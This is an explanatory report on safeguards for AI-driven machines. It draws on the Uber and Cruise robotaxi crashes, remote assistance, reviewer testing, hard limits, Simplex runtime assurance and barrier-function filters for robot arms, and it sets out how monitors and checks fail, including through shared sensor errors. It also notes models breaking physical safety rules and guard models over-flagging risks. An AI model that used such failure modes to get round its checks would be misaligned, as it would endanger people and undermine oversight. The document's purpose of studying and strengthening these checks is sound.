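On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own experimental driving software. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds from the vehicle's data and an inward-facing camera. The table is based on the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

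| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Classification switches among "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software identifies an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
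| 0.2 | Suppression ends; an alarm sounds and a gradual slowdown is due to begin | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software had detected the pedestrian early enough but could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new and often stationary object. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

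Uber had built in the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not to soften an impact. By then it was too late to prevent the collision, so the software did not brake hard.

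The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which could have acted as an independent check. Uber switched it off whenever the experimental software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with the factory system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed perfect sensors, but in a British research centre's track test, the car also avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

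That left the operator, who was streaming a video on her phone. She had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. That is less than the median of 4.6 seconds that drivers watching the road took in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, although those drivers were under no pressure to hurry. Even an attentive operator in Tempe would therefore have had little time to spare, and one who first had to look up and work out what was happening had less.

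The operator had completed the same route 73 times under automated control. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and supervisors rarely looked at the camera footage. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber restored the second person, kept Volvo's braking system on, and installed a camera system that alerts operators who look away for several seconds. It also gradually removed the one-second delay.

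All of Tesla's robotaxis in California still carry a safety driver, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*. Its author took several nearly flawless rides with different companies but points out that they reveal little, because human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes. A safety driver has the same difficulty, because weeks of good driving make it seem that nobody needs to watch.

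### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Some driverless vehicles have nobody on board to take over, so companies employ remote staff to help when the software is unsure how to proceed. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. Their answers show that the staff usually give advice and the software decides what to do with it.

At the truck company Aurora (2026), remote specialists can offer information but cannot steer, brake or accelerate. If nobody responds, the truck is designed to reach safety on its own, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter describes a similar arrangement for its taxis, in which the software sends a question, keeps driving or waiting, and may reject the answer. The software resolves the vast majority of its questions before a human agent replies.

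Two companies give people more power. According to May Mobility's letter, its agents can approve moves outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, although the software must still validate them. Tesla lets remote staff drive the car themselves at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles request help. Waymo's staffing gives only an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, which drove over 4 million miles a week. Assuming for illustration that each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer about 1.4 million requests a week, or one for every three miles driven. One agent for every 43 vehicles is too few to watch them all, and Waymo's *Advice, not control* confirms that agents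 do not continuously monitor the cars.

Remote agents could not prevent a sudden collision either, because a full exchange with the vehicle, including the agent's thinking time, takes seconds. The signal alone takes a median of 150 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo vehicle and an agent in the United States, and 250 milliseconds when the agent is abroad. Agents can still help after a collision. When a Waymo vehicle hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, the remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, the NTSB reports.

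An incident in Austin, Texas, shows how an adviser can influence a car that waits for an answer. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo vehicle stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The software sent an agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash. These preliminary findings come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which does not yet give a cause.

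The vehicle had already done the safe thing, and a person's mistake released it. Waymo says its software can reject bad advice, but it did not do so here. Markey's office says the agent may have lacked a US driving licence, a concern it has about Waymo's staff in the Philippines, but this agent was in Michigan.

Vehicles can also crash under direct remote control. Playtech's *Cinci accidente Tesla Robotaxi ridică întrebări despre cine conduce, de fapt, mașinile*, citing an analysis by the news site Electrek, describes five collisions that happened while a person was driving a Tesla robotaxi remotely. All happened at low speed and nobody was hurt. Tesla does not publish its total number of remote interventions, so outsiders cannot calculate an accident rate.

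Remote assistance is therefore a check only on actions for which the vehicle stops and waits. The driving software determines when a question is sent, so a mistake it makes with high confidence never reaches a person. The register should not list the remote agent as a check on ordinary steering and braking. The lack of this check doesn't make the vehicle dangerous. Waymo reports that, over 127 million miles, its vehicles had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, but if it is right, the software and other mechanisms on board are mostly responsible for the result.

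### Does oversight mainly shift blame?

Some critics think that putting a person in charge of an automated system mostly provides someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the company that designed it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable.

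The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits this argument fairly well. In 2019, Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged the operator with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Yet the NTSB found that Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its failure to counter their complacency contributed to the crash.

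The Uber operator had a working steering wheel and brake but was watching a video, so the case is weak evidence that oversight was impossible. It is better evidence that Uber relied on operators to stay attentive while the car drove itself, which people do badly, and rarely checked whether they did.

The reply to the critics is that oversight works when the person has the time, information and authority that Stanford Law School's standard calls for. The engine-monitoring experiment supports this, since people caught most failures when they had no other task. The Tempe calculation also supports it, since it found that an attentive driver could probably have reacted in time. Neither shows that an organisation can keep someone attentive through months of uneventful shifts, and the NTSB says only that Uber's later changes begin to address the problem.

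Both sides could accept that the clinician using the ventilator adviser can be a real check, and that nobody can meaningfully approve 36,000 commands an hour. They disagree about the cases in between, where a capable person might intervene but usually has no reason to. In those cases, the organisation relying on the person should have to show that they can intervene. Some laws impose a written duty of oversight (see "What does the law require?"), but such a duty does not show that the person can carry it out.

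### How to test a reviewer

The organisation can most easily start with past decisions, counting how often the reviewer refused or changed a command and checking whether the machine then acted differently. An unbroken run of acceptances, like the clinician's 200, may mean that the advice was good or that nobody was reading it. The organisation can't tell which from the log, so it has to insert some deliberate errors and see whether the reviewer catches them.

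Airports already do this with baggage screeners, by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. A hospital could run the test as follows:

1. Experts write commands that are plausible but clearly wrong, such as a setting meant for a much larger patient.
2. Staff disconnect the actuator or use a simulator or mannequin, so that no test command can reach a patient.
3. The organisation mixes a few wrong commands into many correct ones, at unannounced times that include the end of a shift. If errors are too common, the reviewer will be more alert than usual.
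4. For each wrong command, it records whether the reviewer refused it before the action would have taken effect. A refusal one second too late counts as a miss.
5. It also records how many correct commands the reviewer refused, because someone who refuses everything will catch every error.
6. Finally, it confirms on the real equipment, with no patient present, that a refusal actually stops the machine.

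The test for a supervisor would introduce a fault during a movement instead of a wrong command. The repositioning robot could push a mannequin slightly too far while the nurse carries out the usual bedside tasks.

A small test can reveal a bad check, but showing that a check is good takes more trials. If a reviewer catches none of 20 errors, the check is failing. If they catch all 20, their true catch rate could still be as low as 86%, because a reviewer with that rate would have about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence takes 59 catches in a row. The organisation can spread these trials over several months, which also shows whether the reviewer's attention declines.

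When a reviewer does badly on the test, the main problem is usually the conditions of the review rather than the reviewer. The organisation can slow the machine, send fewer and more important decisions for approval, or show the reviewer the facts they were missing, and then repeat the test. Until someone passes, the organisation should write on the last line of the register that nothing stops a bad command.

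## What automatic checks can stand between the model and the machine?

A device can check all 36,000 commands that the hypothetical hospital's delivery robot receives each hour, which no person could do. The simplest devices compare one number with a fixed limit. The most elaborate devices calculate where the machine is heading and adjust the AI's command many times a second. The elaborate devices interrupt the machine's work less, but they depend on more sensors and assumptions, so they have more ways to fail.

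### Hard limits

A hard limit caps one quantity, such as speed, force, dose or the area in which a machine may move. It checks either the command or a measurement of what the machine is doing, and it can reject the command, reduce it to the maximum or cut the power. Some limits need no electronics, because a small motor cannot push hard and a narrow pipe cannot deliver much fluid, whatever the software commands.

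A limit applied only to commands fails when the machine doesn't follow them accurately. If a faulty wheel sensor reports half the true speed, the servo will drive the robot at twice the permitted speed while every command stays within the limit. A limit on measured speed would catch this, but only if the measurement came from a different sensor.

Small errors that each stay below the limit can also add up. Suppose the hospital's insulin pump may deliver at most 0.5 units at a time, and its model sets a dose every five minutes. Twelve maximum doses come to 6 units an hour, which could be far too much for a patient who needs one unit. A second limit on the hourly total would help, but it has to be high enough to allow the insulin needed for a large meal, so smaller overdoses would still pass.

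The patient-repositioning robot has to touch the patient, so it needs limits on force and speed. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people, distinguishes transient contact, where the body part can move away from the robot, from quasi-static contact, where the robot can clamp it against something else. Bed rails make clamping likely, and a force that is acceptable for a factory worker's arm may break a frail patient's arm.

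### Interlocks and protective stops

An interlock permits an action only while some condition holds. The hospital's laboratory arm, for instance, moves only while the door is shut. A protective stop halts a machine automatically when a sensor detects a person or another hazard, whereas an emergency stop needs someone to press it. Interlocks and protective stops use very little information, often just whether a door is open or a zone is clear. Because they don't use the AI's command as an input, they work equally well with any model.

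People defeat interlocks, for example by taping down a door switch that slows their work. Sensors also have blind spots. A scanner that sweeps a horizontal plane at shin height will detect a person's legs but may miss a tray that sticks out from a trolley above that plane.

An interlock on the delivery robot's medicine drawer could close one of the gaps in the hospital's register. The drawer would unlock only after a reader matched the patient's wristband to the medicine order. This would stop the robot from opening the wrong patient's drawer, but not from delivering a medicine that a pharmacist had put in the wrong drawer.

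*ISO/TS 15066 Explained* lists four methods for robots that work beside people. One is to limit power and force, as described above. Another is a monitored stop, in which the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space. A third is hand guiding, in which a person moves the robot directly. NIST explains that the fourth, speed and separation monitoring, prevents contact by limiting the robot's speed and keeping it far enough away.

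#### How far is far enough?

The protective separation distance is the shortest distance that ISO permits between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, give guidance on calculating it. The formula adds six terms:

S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Zₕ + Zᵣ

Suppose the laboratory replaces its door switch with a scanner. The arm moves towards a person at 1 metre per second and takes 0.3 seconds to brake. The person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, a standard figure for walking speed. In the first calculation, a safety controller reacts to the scanner in 0.1 seconds. In the second, the stop has to wait for the AI model to recognise the person, which adds half a second. All the values except the walking speed are invented.

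| Term | Meaning | Safety controller | With model delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | Distance the person walks before the arm has stopped | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.9 = 1.44 m |
| Sᵣ | Distance the arm moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1 × 0.6 = 0.60 m |
| Sₛ | Distance the arm moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
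| Zₕ | Uncertainty in the person's position | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Zᵣ | Uncertainty in the robot's position | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |
| S | Protective separation distance | 1.20 m | 2.50 m |

The half-second delay more than doubles the distance. In a small laboratory, an arm that stops whenever anyone comes within 2.5 metres would hardly ever move, and staff would be tempted to switch the protection off. A fast stop that bypasses the AI model is therefore both safer and more practical.

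Even the shorter distance assumes that people walk. The speeds come from CSA Group's *ISO 13855:2010*, a standard on positioning safeguards that does not cover running, jumping or falling. If a nurse ran towards the arm at 4 metres per second, the first term would rise from 0.64 to 1.60 metres and the total to 2.16 metres.

### How reliable does a stop have to be?

Engineers grade a safety function, such as a protective stop, by how often it fails dangerously. A scanner stuck on "clear" has failed dangerously, because the arm will no longer stop for anyone, while one stuck on "person present" has failed safely, although it halts the work. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, defines five such grades, called performance levels.

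| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average running time per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | More than 1 year |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | More than 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | More than 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | More than 114 years |
| e | Below 10⁻⁷ | More than 1,140 years |

Designers reach the higher levels with better parts, duplicate circuits and automatic self-tests. A chart called a risk graph shows which level a given hazard requires ("Which systems should be reviewed first?").

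AI models make errors far more often. Rachman and colleagues' robot acts as intended 99% of the time and still makes 100 mistakes a day, or about four an hour if it runs around the clock. That is roughly four million times the highest rate of dangerous failures that level d allows, but the two rates are not directly comparable because most of the robot's mistakes are harmless. Even a dangerous failure of a stop hurts someone only if a person needs the stop while it is broken.

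The gap remains large after allowing for this. The rate assumed earlier, one injury every ten days, is about 4 × 10⁻³ injuries an hour, over 40 times the highest rate for level a, the least reliable grade. Matching level d would require fewer than one in four million of the robot's mistakes to be dangerous, and nobody could demonstrate that with a few hundred test runs. Designers can achieve such rates much more easily with a scanner, a relay and a brake.

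A performance level describes how reliably a safety function works, but not whether it is the right function. For example, a scanner could meet level d even if it is pointed away from the area it needs to monitor.

### Runtime assurance

A protective stop keeps people safe by stopping the machine, which is a poor solution for a ventilation system that has to keep running. Runtime assurance lets the machine keep running while a simple, trusted monitor checks it and overrides the complex, untrusted controller when the machine nears a safety limit.

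The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which was about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) appeared. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts. A complex controller, which could be a neural network or a human pilot, normally runs the machine. A monitor checks whether the machine is about to violate a limit, such as by flying into the ground. If so, a switch hands control to a backup controller that engineers have verified in advance.

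The design limits what the AI is allowed to do, so nobody has to prove that the AI is safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents this as a way to cover what testing and verification miss, because no one can anticipate everything a learned controller will encounter. The standard practice F3269, from the standards body ASTM International, sets out a similar arrangement for aircraft whose software is too complex for the usual assurance methods. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for supervising teams of AI agents, also cites applications in spacecraft.

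The hospital could use Simplex for its ventilation optimiser, which currently has no check. Suppose an operating theatre's air pressure has to stay at least 5 pascals above the corridor's to keep corridor air out. The optimiser's worst command could lower the pressure by 1 pascal a minute, and the building's old fixed program would need four minutes to halt the fall. The monitor would then have to switch to the fixed program when the difference falls to 9 pascals, or to 10 if its pressure sensor can be wrong by 1.

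These calculations depend on knowing how fast things can go wrong and how well the backup works. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that relaxes the second requirement, since engineers don't have to verify the backup in advance. Before carrying out a new command, the system checks whether the backup's plan would still keep the machine safe afterwards. If not, the machine follows the last plan that passed. In one case study, the method prevented collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks flying them occasionally issued unsafe commands. The check still needs an accurate model of how the machine moves.

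Protected machines can also interfere with one another. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* warns that giving each component its own Simplex wrapper does not make the whole system safe. In the hospital, two operating theatres might each have a working monitor and backup, but if both backups needed full airflow from the same fan at once, neither theatre would get enough.

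### The Cruise collision

A backup can also do harm by working as designed in the wrong situation. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

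After a fault or collision, a driverless car tries to reach a fallback state called a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or moved it out of traffic, depending partly on which side of the car had been hit.

The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise, which filed the analysis with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found that the collision detector had used tracking data from just before the impact to work out where it occurred. The car's laser sensors were detecting only the pedestrian's raised leg at that moment, so the detector placed her beside the car rather than in front of it. The software therefore pulled the car over instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. The car was already in the outermost lane and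 could have stayed there, but an error in its map marked the spot as unacceptable.

A much simpler measurement ended the drag. The software detected one rear wheel turning differently from the others, treated this as a malfunction, and stopped the car. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving.

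Koopman argues that the car should have waited for the remote staff before moving again. He suggests that Cruise may have preferred a quick pullover because the public had criticised its taxis for blocking traffic. He also argues that the car could have avoided the first impact by braking as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane, whereas Exponent's summary says the impact may have been unavoidable. They agree about the second movement, as Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

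Exponent found no broken part or software fault. The design was inadequate for a person lying under the car, and a test for defective components would not have found the problem. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 affected systems drove 100 miles a day, one would happen every three and a half months to three years. At an average of 20 mph, that is one every 0.5 million to 5 million hours of driving, about as rare as a dangerous failure at performance level c or d.

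Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay still in the same circumstances. The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed its investigation in January 2025. By then, Cruise had ceased business operations, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).

Staying still is not always safe, for example on a railway crossing. In the hospital, freezing the repositioning robot is sensible while the patient lies flat, but dangerous if the patient is half turned and slipping. Pausing the insulin pump protects a patient whose glucose is low, but a pause of many hours can be life-threatening. For each fallback, the organisation has to identify the situations it would make worse and check whether the machine can detect them.

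### Control barrier functions

Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to another, whereas a safety filter changes the AI's command only as much as safety requires. Many filters for robots use a control barrier function, written h(x), where x is the state of the machine and its surroundings. Engineers choose h so that it is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in dangerous states. The safe set is every state with h(x) ≥ 0.

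At each step the filter receives the AI's command, u₀, and solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u₀‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

The filter sends the machine the command u that is nearest to the AI's command among those that satisfy the condition. The constant α, in units of 1/second, determines how quickly the machine may approach the boundary. The condition implies that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), and the right-hand side shrinks but never reaches zero. A machine that starts in the safe set therefore stays in it, as long as the measurements and the model of its motion are exact.

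Suppose the delivery robot has to stay 0.5 metres from obstacles. If d is the distance to the nearest one, then h = d − 0.5. The AI requests 1.5 metres per second straight towards a parked trolley 1.3 metres away, so h is 0.8. Driving at speed v reduces the distance by v metres each second, so dh/dt = −v. With α at 1 per second, the condition becomes −v ≥ −0.8, and the filter cuts the robot's speed to 0.8 metres per second. One second later the robot is 0.79 metres from the trolley, and the filter allows only 0.29 metres per second.

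With α at 2, the limit would be 1.6 metres per second and the filter would not change the AI's request. The robot would then approach faster and brake later and harder, at up to 3 metres per second squared, which might tip over its load. Engineers have to set α to suit the brakes.

The filter depends on an accurate distance measurement. If the camera placed the trolley 0.3 metres too far away, the filter would allow 1.1 metres per second. Accounting for movement matters even more. If a person were walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second, dh/dt would be −v − 1, and the condition would require the robot to reverse at 0.2 metres per second. A filter that treated the person as stationary would still let the robot drive forwards, and the person would be inside the half-metre margin about 0.6 seconds later.

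### Tests on vision-language-action models

Researchers have begun to put such filters between VLAs and robot arms. Most of the tests use SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which the arm has to move one object without disturbing another. *VLSA* (2025) introduced AEGIS, a filter in which a vision-language model identifies the most critical obstacle and a barrier function then corrects the arm's commands.

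AEGIS protects only the region around the gripper and assumes the obstacle doesn't move. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends the protection to the wrist and forearm and tracks the obstacle with a camera. Agarwal tested a VLA called π0.5 with and without filters, under five patterns of obstacle movement and with the obstacle still. The table gives the averages.

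| Filter | Collisions | Task completed | Task completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.62% | 62.93% | 29.35% |
| AEGIS | 35.74% | 62.55% | 44.90% |
| Agarwal's filter | 27.27% | 61.38% | 50.43% |

A "collision" here means that the obstacle moved by more than a millimetre, so some collisions were trivial. If only runs with recorded contact between robot and obstacle are counted, the filter reduced the collision rate from 53.85% to 13.17%. In tests on a real arm, with a person carrying the obstacle, the arm touched it in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without. The arm completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without.

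Poor camera data explains only part of the remaining collisions. In one test, Agarwal gave the filter the obstacle's exact shape and motion, which no real robot would have. The arm still collided in 18.43% of runs, compared with 22.44% when the filter relied on cameras and 45.99% without a filter. The filter did not protect the elbow or upper arm, and it only approximated how the other parts of the arm would move. It also recalculates at intervals, while the mathematical guarantee assumes continuous control. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

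The filter made the arm safer but sometimes kept it from finishing its task. In tests with stationary obstacles, the share of runs in which the arm avoided the obstacle but failed its task rose from 1.5% to 21.94% when the filter covered the gripper, wrist and forearm. That trade-off would be worth accepting beside a patient, but not in a warehouse.

Averages also hide large differences between tasks. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports results for eight scenarios with moving objects. AEGIS avoided collisions in every run of two scenarios, but in only 32% of runs in another. The paper's own method, which applies the constraint while the model generates its movement, avoided collisions in 46% to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario. An organisation would need to test a filter on its own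 tasks.

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly why up-to-date positions matter. It compares a filter that locates the obstacle once, at the start, with one that updates the obstacle's position at every step. Averaged over four groups of tasks with moving obstacles, the arm collided in 76% of runs without a filter, 71% with the one-time filter and 27% with the updating filter. With stationary obstacles, the arm collided slightly less often with the one-time filter (21% of runs) than with the updating filter (27%), but the one-time filter had the advantage of exact positions from the simulator.

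#### When no command is safe

If people approach the delivery robot from both sides, there may be no command that satisfies the condition for both. Designers have handled this case in different ways. Park and colleagues' filter brings the arm to an emergency stop. Agarwal's prototype carries out the AI's original command and logs the event, so the protection disappears in what may be the most dangerous moments. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) describes a third option, a "slack variable" that lets the filter exceed the limit at a mathematical penalty. A buyer should ask which of these a product uses, because the term "barrier-function safety filter" fits all of them.

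All of these filters are research prototypes. The researchers put an obstacle near the arm or in its path in every run, so the collision rates do not predict how often an arm would hit something in ordinary use. But a filter that leaves collisions in a quarter of such runs cannot replace a protective stop, though it could reduce how often the stop is needed.

### Shared sensors and shared mistakes

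An automatic check multiplies the protection only if it and the model fail for different reasons. Suppose a robot's model fails to detect a person in one of every 1,000 encounters, and a separate monitor has the same miss rate. If the misses are unrelated, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. If a tenth of the model's misses have a cause, such as glare, that also blinds the monitor, both miss the person about once in 10,000 encounters. That is 100 times as often, although each one's own miss rate is unchanged.

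Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Two copies of the same software, for example, contain the same faults and will make the same mistake at the same time. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where shared software faults are the main common-cause concern in digital controls. The established defence is design diversity, which means building the check differently from the thing it checks.

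A model and its check are especially likely to share perception errors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes how a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, then an unsafe plan and finally a dangerous action. A check on the final action doesn't help if it relies on the same misclassification. In the Cruise crash, the car chose its fallback using the same tracking data that had lost the pedestrian. The wheel-speed sensors, which did not depend on that data, stopped the car without any part of the system recognising a person.

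The VLA filters are less independent of the model than they may look. In Agarwal's test on a real arm, the model and the filter used the same depth camera, so a frozen image would have misled both. Park and colleagues' filter depends more on the model. It uses the VLA's attention, an internal signal of which parts of the image the model is focusing on, to decide which object the arm is supposed to touch, and treats everything else as an obstacle. This takes under a millisecond, but if the model wrongly focuses on someone's hand, the filter could stop protecting the hand. When the signal is unclear, the filter treats every object as an obstacle, a sensible precaution that doesn't help if the signal is clear but wrong.

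An organisation can test whether one fault would disable both the model and its check. Staff put a dummy in the delivery robot's path, cover the robot's camera and see whether the scanner still stops the wheels. They can repeat the test with the AI's computer frozen, the network unplugged and a wrong map loaded. They should also find out whether a single software update can change both.

### Hazards that nobody specified

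A filter protects only against hazards that someone has specified and a sensor can measure. The function h is calculated from numerical measurements, such as distance, pressure or temperature. A robot with a perfect barrier function for collisions can still pour the wrong chemical, because h does not account for chemicals.

Letting an AI model specify the hazard makes the filter more flexible, but brings back the problem of trusting a model. Agarwal's system uses a vision-language model to name the object that needs protection. In 6 of 624 runs, the model gave a plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected the wrong object.

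Other researchers train the filter to recognise hazards that are hard to put into a formula, such as spilling. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a learned filter that prevented a robot from spilling the contents of a bag, but also prevented it from lifting the bag. One reason is that a filter trained only to sort states into "safe" and "unsafe" cannot tell a slightly risky action from a very risky one until the robot has almost reached an unsafe state. The paper proposes measures of danger that change more gradually, but an organisation would still have to test whether such a filter had learned the right hazard.

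The table shows checks the hospital could add to the five systems that send commands to an actuator, and an error that each check would miss.

| System (illustration) | Possible automatic check | What it measures | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor delivery robot | Barrier filter in addition to the scanner; wristband reader on the drawer | Distance; patient's identity | The right drawer contains the wrong medicine |
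| Patient-repositioning robot | Force limit in the arms | Force on the patient | A permitted force on a broken hip |
| Closed-loop insulin pump | Hourly dose limit; pause when a second sensor reads low glucose | Insulin delivered; glucose | An excessive dose within the limit, before glucose has fallen |
| Ventilation optimiser | Switch to the old fixed program | Air pressure in each theatre | Correct pressure, but air from a blocked filter |
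| Laboratory agent | Volume limit; barcode reader on the liquid handler | Volume; label on the bottle | The right label on the wrong liquid |

Some of these errors can be caught only with another sensor, such as a gauge on the air filter. Others depend on what an object or instruction means, which no measurement of distance or force can capture ("Can the AI model be trusted to check itself?"). The hospital's register should also state what each check measures, such as "objects at shin height" for the delivery robot's scanner.

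## Can the AI model be trusted to check itself?

Some dangers depend on what things are, and a scanner or force limit cannot detect them. The hypothetical hospital's delivery robot could hand a bowl of hot soup to a four-year-old while staying within its speed, distance and force limits. Its laboratory agent could pour a permitted volume of bleach into an acidic cleaner and release chlorine gas. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic safety" for common-sense constraints of this kind, which are too numerous to list. Its examples include keeping a soft toy off a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

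Language models contain a great deal of information about everyday things such as soup, children and bleach, so developers ask them to judge whether an action involving these things is dangerous. A model might refuse a plainly harmful order but fail to notice a hazard in an ordinary one. It might also notice the hazard and still choose an unsafe way to do the task. These three abilities need separate tests, because current models are much better at refusing harmful orders than at acting safely.

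### Written rules and safety training

The simplest method is to put rules in the model's instructions. Sermanet and colleagues call these rules a "constitution". The model receives the rules, a camera image and a proposed action, and answers whether the action violates a rule. In one example, the proposed action was for a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model answered that this was a fire hazard, cited the relevant rule and proposed turning the stove off first.

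A model can also write the rules. Sermanet and colleagues had AI models edit photographs of homes and offices to make the scenes riskier, for instance by adding a small child next to the robot, and then write rules against what could go wrong. They tested the rules on the first ASIMOV benchmark, which measures how often a model agrees with people about whether an action is undesirable in a situation described in words or images. With the best generated rules, the model agreed with people 84.3% of the time, more than with human-written rules or no rules. The same process produced the questions and the rules, so the rules may work less well in other settings, such as a hospital.

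Long, detailed rules held up better than short ones when the underlying model was compromised. A short rule such as "do no harm" leaves nearly all the judgement to the model.

A rule also helps only if the model can recognize when it applies. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ASIMOV-2.0, a second version of the benchmark. Each model received a generated image and a rule about a robot's limits, such as a maximum load of 20 kilograms, and had to point to the objects the robot could safely handle. Models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They did worst on rules about what a gripper can hold. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the test involved no robot.

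Safety training changes the model itself. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on 200 more examples with worked reasoning. In each example, the model lists every object, marks whether it satisfies the rule, and points only to those that do. They then used reinforcement learning to penalise any remaining violations. The trained model broke fewer rules than any of the others, and its reasoning was half as long. But the training images were made the same way as the test images, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a real ward.

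A buyer can't infer much about how safely a model plans physical actions from the developer's description of its training. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) found that none of the models it evaluated had documented training specifically for safe physical planning. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 81.4 for "safety intention" and GPT-5.1 scored 54.5, although OpenAI discloses the same safety method for both. The reasoning setting may explain part of the difference, but an organisation should not assume that a newer model has better physical judgement.

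### Reviewers and simulated outcomes

A second model can review the first one's plan. *EMBGuard* (2026) argues that agents responsible for both the task and its safety tend to miss risks when they focus on the task, and to see too many when they focus on safety. It proposes a separate guard model that identifies hazards and sends feedback to the agent. Its guards have only 2 and 4 billion parameters, but they performed about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

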